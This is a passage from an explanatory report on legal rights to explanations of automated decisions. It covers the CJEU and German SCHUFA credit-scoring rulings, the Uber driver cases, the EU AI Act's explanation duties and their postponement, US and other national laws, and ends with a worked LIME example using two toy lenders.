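The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had computed with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's.

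To see why each item matters, suppose the agency gives people aged 25 to 29 a value of 2 and people aged 30 to 34 a value of 4, and CK is 29. She would learn from her own value that she got 2 for age, and from the intervals that her next birthday would double it. She could use the formula to recalculate the whole score, as the Houston teachers had wanted to do. But the explanation she received would still be false if the agency had described a formula it did not use. The expert included the list of other people's scores to guard against this, since a false formula would probably not reproduce them. This check requires data about those people, who have their own privacy rights.

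The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless without a way to check what controllers disclosed, because any controller could give incorrect information. It had good grounds for this worry in CK's case, and referred the matter to the Court of Justice in 2022.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice began with the words of Article 15(1)(h), which differ between the EU's languages. The equivalent of "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish and Polish. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be useful, relevant, important and easy to understand. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles". The court combined the two and held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles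 actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result.

The court then considered the purpose of the right, which for automated decisions is mainly to let people give their view and contest the result. To do that, they need to know the reasons for the decision, as the football trainer Heylens did. Drawing on recital 71, the court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. This largely settled the scholarly dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court also rejected the narrower view that people can ask only about the system in general.

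The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The expert's list was therefore not an adequate answer as it stood, although the court did not rule out any of the other items on it. The controller should find simple ways to tell the person about its criteria. Under the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", and German judges have since read the ruling that way.

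Under the ruling, the complexity of the computation does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The ruling therefore has no counterpart to the Council of Europe's proviso about technical feasibility, and a lender that buys a neural network it cannot explain faces a legal problem.

The court suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in 2017 as a way to inform people without revealing how the model works. Such an explanation is short and easy to understand, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the judgment because "with one more year at your address you would have passed" reveals hardly anything about the procedure or the principles. The court said only that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient for profiling of this kind.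 If CK had learned that she would have passed as a man, or if she were ten years older, she could not have used this to improve her score, but it would have given her a good start on a discrimination claim.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, but the court did not give CK the means of checking that the expert wanted her to have. If the agency had never shown her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand it under her ordinary right to see her data. If there really were two different results, the agency had to explain the difference. People can also use the ordinary right of access to check whether their data are correct, though this can be difficult. One complainant in vzbv's report wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long they had lived at an address. SCHUFA would do so only if shown an official certificate, which the complainant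 had to pay for, and it did not disclose where its own figure came from.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where it would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must now give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the controller's interest against the person's. The authority or court may then order the controller to disclose everything, part of it or conceivably very little, but it cannot let the controller withhold all information. EU trade secrets law already lets courts restrict who sees confidential documents and attends hearings, though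 at least one person from each side and their lawyers must have access.

The company can no longer judge its own claim to secrecy, as it in effect did under the old practice. But the person gains less than it may seem, because she may have to trust an official who has seen the formula when she has not, and the official may need an expert to understand it. An expert before the court could, however, make the comparison with other people's scores without showing her those scores, which would solve the privacy problem with the Vienna list.

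### Four cases against SCHUFA

German courts have since had to apply these requirements to ordinary requests. People who asked SCHUFA about their scores had usually received little they could use. According to a conference talk by Blasek (2025), they got general information, the rough method (such as "logistic regression") and the scores, but were not told which facts counted or how much weight each carried.

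One of them received a letter dated 4 October 2023 with a table of every score SCHUFA had sent out about him in the past twelve months. The letter rated groups of data, such as past defaults, recent credit activity and length of credit history, on a scale from "++" down to minus signs, and gave probabilities that he would meet his obligations. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that these probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank. The letter did not explain the difference. His record might have changed, SCHUFA might have used another version of the score, or one of the figures might have been wrong.

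The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation, but the appeal court in Dresden granted part of it in October 2025. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft* (roughly, how informative it is). SCHUFA appealed in this case and three parallel ones.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the orders against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back to the Dresden court. It agreed that SCHUFA's calculation was an automated decision. But it held that the right to an explanation depends on whether the score actually harmed anyone, which the Dresden court had thought irrelevant. SCHUFA owes an explanation of a score only if a third party relied decisively on it in dealing with the person. SCHUFA says that it computes its "base score" purely for consumers' information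 and sends it to no one. If the Dresden court accepts this, nobody can demand an explanation of the base score under the GDPR.

A customer refused by a bank can rarely prove how the bank reached its decision. The Nuremberg appeal court had nevertheless put the whole burden of proof on the customer, reasoning that the credit agency, SCHUFA, cannot see how the bank decided either (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). The Federal Court rejected this approach, versions of which it found at six appeal courts, on the principle that people must be able to use their EU rights in practice. The customer now has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an adverse decision around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the bank refused for some other reason.

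SCHUFA argued that banking law already obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges replied that one cannot infer from this duty how much weight banks give the score in practice. It seems fair to put the risk on SCHUFA. It may not know why a bank refused someone, but it can ask, because the bank is its customer.

Where the right exists, the 2023 letter did not satisfy it. SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at its rating for each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also address obvious questions, such as why scores differ widely, but it does not have to reveal the complete formula. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges rejected the general claim that explaining the weighting would expose a protected algorithm. Twelve years earlier, the same court had let SCHUFA keep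 its weights secret.

The claimants also have to rewrite two of their requests, because "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* were too vague to enforce. The court added that the GDPR gives no right to information on how scientifically robust a scoring model is, so Article 15 would not help the consumer in Hesse, who wanted to know what justified counting a flat.

### A victory for whom?

Commentators have read the judgments in opposite ways. SCHUFA celebrated them as a success, since it had won all four appeals. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, sees more clarity for consumers but also higher hurdles. Pfitzer thinks the court made it considerably easier for consumers to prove their case. The disagreement is partly about which earlier rulings to compare the judgments with. Claimants must meet a condition that the Dresden rulings did not impose, but they are far better off than under Nuremberg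 and the other strict appeal courts. Most people in Germany lived under courts that had not followed Dresden.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption that a score caused a refusal if the refusal came immediately after the score was sent. She calls this a lightning-and-thunder rule. But she objects that people can find out how the scoring works only after they have been refused a loan or flat. In her view, this reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage.

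The wording of the GDPR gives her some support. Articles 13 and 14 require meaningful information about the logic when the controller obtains the data, before any refusal, and the Court of Justice has held that Article 15 forms a whole with them. It would be odd for a person to be entitled to the information in advance but then unable to request it until she suffers harm. But all three articles refer to automated decisions under Article 22, which requires a significant effect, and an unused score has had no such effect. CK and OQ had both been refused, so the Court has not had to decide the point.

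A new statute may make this dispute less important for credit scores in Germany. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. According to the text in the parliamentary committee report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), scoring is permitted under conditions. Scores may not use age, sex, name, address data, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or specially protected data such as health. This list would have excluded all three factors that the Vienna expert gave as examples in CK's case. The text does not define address data, so it is unclear whether the ban covers the length of time at an address, which SCHUFA's new score uses.

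On request, whoever produces a score must disclose:

- the person's data and the criteria used
- the weighting of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most strongly
- the *Aussagekraft* of the specific score
- the scores themselves and who received them

The person may also contest a decision based on the score, give her view and have a human decide. This text does not make the right to information depend on a refusal, so a person who is merely curious seems to have it too. That would answer much of Hubrig's objection, at least for credit scores.

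The second and third items, however, use the same phrases that the Federal Court found too vague in the Dresden orders. A statute can be more general than a court order, which has to specify exactly what SCHUFA must hand over. But a claimant who copies the statute's wording into her application may well be told that it is too vague, like the four claimants in Dresden. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that an earlier draft of the provision would fail to create legal certainty, and objected in particular to its complete ban on address data. vzbv expects the section to strengthen consumers' rights, but doubts remain about whether it will cover all external credit scores.

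### Drivers, apps and symbolic humans

Outside credit scoring, the most important disputes have been about work. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some drivers wanted to know why Uber had blocked their accounts for suspected fraud, and others wanted to know how the apps assigned rides, set prices and rated drivers.

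Uber argued that its employees reviewed suspected fraud before blocking anyone, which would have taken these decisions outside Article 22. The court was not convinced that the reviews were much more than a formality, and treated the decisions as solely automated. It reached the same conclusion about several other functions, including Ola's fraud probability score, because they significantly affected what drivers could earn. The companies had to explain the main factors behind these decisions and could not refuse by making a general appeal to trade secrets.

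The reviews mattered because Article 22 covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. If a company adds a reviewer who only approves the software's decisions, the duty to explain remains. If the reviewer actually examines the case and sometimes overrules the software, the duty under Article 15(1)(h) may disappear, even where the software's output still largely determines the outcome. An employee can therefore get less information about the algorithm because a person reviewed her file. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, since it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive also has its own rule for lenders. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a survey of cases from across the EU, argues that the GDPR rulings can help courts interpret the AI Act's right to an explanation, which leaves many of the same issues open.

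Data protection authorities can also act without waiting for individuals to sue. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, reported the largest such case so far on automated decisions in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). The case began when a human rights organisation submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. It went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

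The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. These drivers lost their income from Uber. The authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros for making these decisions without human involvement and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber has ended the practices but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Unlike the Amsterdam judgments, the fine does not give any driver an explanation, but it gives companies a financial reason to explain such systems before drivers ask.

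### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The proposed version would instead state when companies and authorities may make such decisions. The three grounds of contract, law and consent would remain, but a company could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the same decision. Under the current text, a court could find that a lender did not need to automate a decision because a human could have made it.

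The proposal would keep the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved. A separate change could affect that duty indirectly by allowing controllers to refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies might try to use this change to refuse applicants who want an explanation mainly as evidence for a lawsuit, although the Court of Justice has held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest the decision. Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the amendments, and the existing Article 22 applies until they do.

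## What do the EU AI Act and laws in other countries require?

The November 2025 package also proposed changes to the EU's AI Act, and these moved faster than the GDPR amendments. They became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed most of the Act's rules on explanation before they took effect.

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It puts duties on the *provider*, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. The duties discussed here concern "high-risk" systems, especially those that Annex III lists by purpose. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the list includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, decide on public benefits, filter job applications, grade students, assess asylum claims or help judges apply the law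 to facts.

The Act counts a system as AI only if it infers how to produce its output. Recital 12 excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, so BOSCO, Spain's software for electricity discounts, would probably fall outside the Act. Applicants for the discount still have to rely on administrative and data protection law.

### Five duties and who owes them

Suppose a software company sells a bank a model that scores mortgage applicants. The company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is the affected person. Under each of five articles, one of these parties or an authority gets information about the model.

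Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation before it sells the model, and Article 18 requires the company to keep it available to the authorities for ten years. The applicant has no right to see it. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the general logic of the system, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, the relevance of its parameters, and test results, including results on possible discrimination. Of the five duties, this one comes closest to requiring an interpretation of the model. But engineers could supply nearly everything on the list by describing how they built and tested the model, and nothing on the list clearly requires them to find out what the hidden units of a neural network have learned.

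For some systems, an independent *notified body* checks the documentation. Under Annex VII, it may examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting all other reasonable means of verifying compliance. Among the systems listed in Annex III, this outside check currently applies only to biometric ones, such as facial recognition. The provider of a credit model assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the model's parameters before a bank starts using it.

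Article 13 requires the company to make its system transparent enough for the bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualification lets the company argue that its system has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe. It would still have to show that the bank can interpret the output, which is hard when the output is only a number between 0 and 100.

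Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its capacities and limits, correctly interpret its output, and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company must take account of the "interpretation tools and methods available", so what a loan officer can expect depends on the state of the technology. The bank must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

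Article 26(11) is the first provision about the applicant herself. It requires the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system on her, even if the system only assists a human who makes the decision. The bank does not have to explain anything at this stage. Article 86 then lets her ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | What they must provide | Does it reach the model's internals? | Applies to Annex III systems from |
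|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | Documentation of design, logic and tests | Partly, as a description of the design | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Provider, with the deployer choosing the staff | Human overseers | Means to understand, interpret and override the system | Only as far as available tools allow | 2 December 2027 |
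| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that the deployer is using the system | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | No | 2 August 2026 on paper (disputable) |

The authorities thus get the most information about the model, and the person affected by the decision gets the least. This is common in product safety law, where an inspector reads the crash-test report and the driver gets a manual. This arrangement works less well for someone who has to contest a decision herself, because she depends on what the bank tells her, and the bank depends on what the company told it.

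### Article 86, condition by condition

Neither the Commission's original draft of the AI Act nor the member states' version contained a right to an explanation. The European Parliament added one in June 2023. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe this right, now in Article 86, as the only one in the Act that belongs to affected persons in the strict sense. People can also complain to a market surveillance authority, but Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this deserves to be called a remedy.

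Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 job applications, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and invites five people to an interview. Nobody read the application of the woman ranked 140th, so software alone rejected her and she can use the GDPR. The recruiter did read the application of the man ranked 15th, who was also rejected. If the recruiter gave it real consideration, the GDPR right probably does not apply, and Article 86 becomes important.

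He first has to show that the employer made its decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 narrows this to decisions based *mainly* on the output, which might exclude him, since the recruiter also considered his application. Wendehorst and Dorffner favour a broader test, under which it should be enough that the employer's use of the output was liable to influence the result substantially. They argue that Parliament must have wanted to go further than the GDPR. Their test would help him if the recruiter saw "15" next to his name and assumed that the candidates ranked above him were better. The broader test seems right, because otherwise the article would add very little to the GDPR.

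The decision must also have legal effects or affect him in a similarly significant way, and he must consider that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording is "they consider", he can ask for an explanation without first proving the discrimination it might reveal.

The right under Article 86 does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as a system that controls the water supply. It also applies only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider may classify a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot do this if the system profiles people, so most credit models should still count as high-risk. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a valid classification by the provider also removes the right under Article 86, but that a deployer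 cannot avoid its obligations by claiming it used a high-risk system in a harmless way. Otherwise any employer could avoid a request for an explanation by playing down the software's influence.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, Amnesty International and others, objects to how much this leaves to providers. A provider that exempts its system must still register it in a public EU database, but after the amendments the public entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons. An applicant told that Article 86 does not apply will find it harder to check that claim.

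Paragraph 2 allows exceptions under EU or national law, which could matter most in policing and migration. Under paragraph 3, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Lawyers call this a *subsidiarity clause*, and it is important in credit, where other EU law already gives people a right to an explanation.

If he meets all the conditions, the applicant can have the employer explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the role, the employer could say that the software ranked everyone and the recruiter read only the top 20. For the main elements, it might say that the recruiter preferred candidates with sales experience. Neither statement explains why the software ranked him 15th. The article is unclear on whether he can ask for that too, but Recital 171 says that the explanation should give people a basis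 for exercising their rights. An explanation that omits the ranking factors gives him no such basis if he suspects that the ranking penalised his age.

Article 86 therefore covers more decisions than the GDPR right, but may require a less detailed account of the algorithm than the Court of Justice demanded in *Dun & Bradstreet*. It goes further in one respect, because the main elements of a decision include what the human contributed, which is closer to reasons in the legal sense than any list of model inputs.

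The rules for enforcing the right to an explanation are weak. The Act provides for fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain articles. These include all of Article 26, so a bank that hides its use of a system risks such a fine, but they don't include Article 86. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, and these penalties could cover refusals to explain. The applicant could also sue for damages, but Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the harm would mainly be a worse chance of challenging the decision, which is hard to value in money.

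He may not know that the employer used AI, although the notice under Article 26(11) is meant to inform him. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a deployer who gives no notice should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used AI, including how common such systems are in the sector. Courts have not yet adopted this idea.

### Why loan applicants will mostly use other laws

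Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, but the subsidiarity clause means that a refused borrower usually will not rely on Article 86. If a score largely determines the outcome, the GDPR already gives her a right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right in the AI Act.

For ordinary consumer loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers much of what remains. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, if a lender's creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and have the lender review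 the assessment and the refusal. When the lender turns her down, it must tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment.

The word "involves" closes a gap in the GDPR. A bank must still provide the explanation even if a loan officer studies every file, because automated processing was involved. The customer also requests it from the lender, which made the decision, and doesn't have to show how much weight the score carried.

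The directive also restricts the information a lender may consider. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the main limits are that the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may not use specially protected data, such as health data, or data from social networks. A consumer who learns that her length of residence lowered her score could argue that this is not an economic circumstance. The consumer in Hesse who asked what a flat had to do with finances would have a legal rule to cite against a lender, though not necessarily against SCHUFA.

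Article 86 keeps a smaller role because the directive does not cover mortgages and generally stops at loans of 100,000 euros. If a loan officer makes a genuine decision about a mortgage with the help of a score, neither the GDPR right nor the directive may apply, and the borrower would need Article 86. But that article covers decisions by the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system "under its authority". A bank that buys a finished score from an agency might argue that it is not a deployer because the agency runs the system. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap under the GDPR in *SCHUFA Holding* and would have good reason to do so again.

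### Did the delay include Article 86?

Regulation 2026/1744 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26. These sections will apply on 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so that article applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) says more generally that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

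So Article 86 formally applies already. Whether anyone can use it is another matter, for two reasons.

One problem is that the Article 86 right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk under that rule until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that the legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

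The bank has a stronger argument under Article 111, which covers high-risk systems that are on the market before the new rules start. The Act applies to the "operators" of these systems, a term that includes deployers, "only if" the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. EDRi takes the date for Annex III systems to be 2 December 2027. Read literally, the article would therefore exempt private deployers of systems already in use today from Article 86, even after 2027, as long as the systems' designs don't change significantly.

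Recital 39 of the amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this literal reading. It describes the grace period as time for providers and refers to requirements and certification for the systems themselves, but explaining a decision does not require anyone to redesign or recertify a model. A court could therefore limit the exemption to duties about design, although the text refers to "this Regulation" without any such limit. Until a court rules, a refused applicant should rely on another right if she has one.

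The grace period could last a long time for private companies. A provider that sold one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on a fixed date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives as 2 August 2030. A welfare office might therefore use an old system for almost four more years before the full rules apply.

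### Was the delay justified?

EU legislators adopted the Commission's main argument that companies could not comply because the tools for compliance were missing. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. The Official Journal text says that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The facts support part of this argument. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found in July 2026 that only five member states had fully notified their contact points to the Commission, and three more were awaiting final national decisions. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft.

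EDRi replies that the Commission should have solved these problems with guidance and money for the authorities. In a paper written before the final vote, it argues that the delay leaves people without protection in areas such as benefits, policing and migration, where the use of AI is growing. It also objects that the grace period encourages providers to rush systems onto the market before December 2027 to avoid the full requirements. And it accuses the Commission of relying heavily on talks with industry without a proper impact assessment.

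The lack of technical standards is a fairly good reason to postpone Articles 11, 13 and 14, because a provider can't easily prove that its system is "sufficiently transparent" without an agreed way to measure this. It is a much weaker reason to postpone the notice under Article 26(11), because a bank does not need a technical standard to write "we used an AI system to assess your application". The legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for this duty with little downside, but they postponed it with the rest. As a result, a person may now have a right to ask about an AI system that the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell her about.

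The delay also makes it harder for deployers to explain their decisions honestly. A bank can only explain what it understands, and the provider of its AI system does not yet have to give it the information required by Article 13. If people can already invoke Article 86, a deployer may have to explain decisions sixteen months before the provider has to supply that information.

### Reasons for a refusal: the United States

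American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse action notice*, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application. In the notice, the lender must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

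The official commentary on the rule requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to repaying a loan. If a scoring system counted the age of her car against her, the lender has to say so. The lender may not omit a principal reason, but it does not have to say how a factor works or defend its use. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

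For points-based systems, the commentary's suggested methods for choosing the reasons include comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 100 points for payment history and 60 for length of credit history. People who only just passed average 150 and 90, so she is 50 points short on payment history and 30 short on length, and payment history comes first. All applicants average 120 and 95, so by that comparison she is 20 short on payment history and 35 short on length, and length comes first. Both comparisons are accurate and the commentary allows either, so the principal reason depends partly on which group the lender compares her with.

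The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it took the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is too complex to understand. It warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations. Lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In September 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of what she buys, "purchasing history" is probably too general a reason.

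It is unclear how far the bureau still supports this guidance. Under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and reduced its enforcement work. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend the regulation concerned other matters, such as *disparate impact* (rules that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group). Applicants can also sue lenders under the statute, so a lender that sent vaguer notices because of the change in leadership would be taking a considerable risk.

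Colorado's 2024 AI law would have extended the idea beyond credit by requiring deployers to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and health care, including how far and in what way the AI system contributed. The legislature delayed the law to June 2026. The White House criticised it in an executive order of December 2025, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires a plain-language description of an adverse decision and of the technology's role in it, which is closer to Article 86 than to Regulation B.

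California's requirements come from its privacy law. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions must, on request, give people information about the technology's logic and the result in their case. The information must allow them to understand how the technology processed their data to produce the output. Businesses may withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy statute excludes data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many bank customers will not benefit and will still depend on the adverse action notice.

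### Criteria, logic or only the use of a computer

Outside the EU and the United States, legislators disagree about what the account should describe. The table arranges the laws by that question.

| Place and law | What someone must explain | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Regulation B | Specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Applicant | In force |
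| Colorado, 2026 law replacing the 2024 AI law | The adverse decision and the technology's role in it | Affected person | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| California, automated decision rules | The logic, and how it produced the person's result | Person who asks | Compliance due from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Final result, main criteria and an overview of training data, where technically feasible | Affected person or user | In force since January 2026, with fines initially on hold |
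| China, Personal Information Protection Law | A decision with a major effect on the person's rights | Person who asks | In force since November 2021 |
| Brazil, data protection law | Criteria and procedures of a solely automated decision | Person who asks | In force; a broader AI bill passed the Senate in December 2024 |
| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about significant automated decisions | Affected person | Main data protection changes in force since February 2026 |
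| Australia, Privacy Act amendments | Types of data and decisions for which the organisation uses computer programs | The public, in a privacy policy | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act has the most detailed requirement for the model itself. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for loan screening and hiring, need a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train the system, as far as is technically feasible. The Council of Europe's explanatory report includes a similar limit. South Korea's data protection law also lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

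China gives individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their interests, and a right to refuse decisions made by automated means alone. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have also had to file the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the internet regulator, which gives the authorities information that users can't get. The EU's technical documentation has a similar effect, but the Chinese filing serves to control public opinion as well as protect consumers.

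Brazilian law lets a person ask for a review of a solely automated decision and for clear information on the criteria and procedures behind it. The law does not guarantee that a human will carry out the review, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. If the company withholds information on the criteria or procedures as a commercial secret, an unusual provision lets the data protection authority audit the system for discrimination. The person may still never learn why the company turned her down, but the risk of an audit gives the company a reason not to claim secrecy lightly.

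Britain has loosened the rule on automated decisions that it inherited from the EU. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without a contract, a specific law or consent, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health. They must give people information about the decisions, let them comment, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. People still have the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account when interpreting this right, but they do not have to follow it.

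Australia requires the least. An organisation covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its computer programs use, and what kinds of decisions they make or substantially contribute to, if those decisions could significantly affect people. This duty applies to simple programs as well as AI, so it would cover a system like BOSCO. But the policy need only give a general description, and the new duty doesn't give someone who has been refused a loan the right to ask what happened in her own case.

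## How is a single automated decision explained, step by step?

Where the law lets an applicant ask how her own case was decided, the bank has to work out an answer. If it used a points table, this takes a little arithmetic. If it used a model that nobody can read, it usually applies a post-hoc method such as LIME, SHAP or counterfactual search. The answers these methods give can look alike and still lead an applicant to do the wrong thing, which is easiest to see with models small enough to check by hand.

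### Two lenders

Suppose an applicant has high debts and past arrears, meaning late or missed payments. Two lenders use models whose only inputs are these two facts, and both refuse anyone with a risk score of 50 or more. The four possible combinations of these facts are equally common.

| Record | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| High debts and arrears | 70 (refusal) | 70 (refusal) |
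| High debts only | 10 (loan) | 70 (refusal) |
| Arrears only | 10 (loan) | 70 (refusal) |
| Neither | 10 (loan) | 10 (loan) |

Lender A objects only to the combination, while Lender B objects to either problem. The applicant scores 70 with both and gets two refusals.

### LIME: imitate the model near one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It fits a simple formula that imitates the model for records close to the applicant's:

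1. Make altered copies of her record by switching some of its facts off.
2. Run every copy through the model and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real record and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few inputs to the weighted scores, and report its coefficients.

Our applicant has only four possible records, so the program can try them all. Suppose σ is such that the weight halves with each changed fact. The real record then has a weight of 1, the two records with one change have ½ each, and the record with two changes has ¼. The best-fitting formulas, counting each problem as 1 if present and 0 if absent, are:

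Lender A: score ≈ −16.7 + 40 × debts + 40 × arrears

Lender B: score ≈ 36.7 + 20 × debts + 20 × arrears

If the applicant received the whole formula and the threshold, she could work out what to do. Clearing one problem would lower her estimated score with Lender A from 63.3 to 23.3, well under 50. With Lender B, it would fall from 76.7 to 56.7, still too high. But a LIME explanation typically shows only the coefficients, and she cannot tell from "40 and 40" or "20 and 20" whether clearing one problem is enough.

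The formula is an approximation, since the model's real score was 70 in both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and telling the user the result. They concede that there may be no linear formula that fits if the model is very irregular even close to the applicant.

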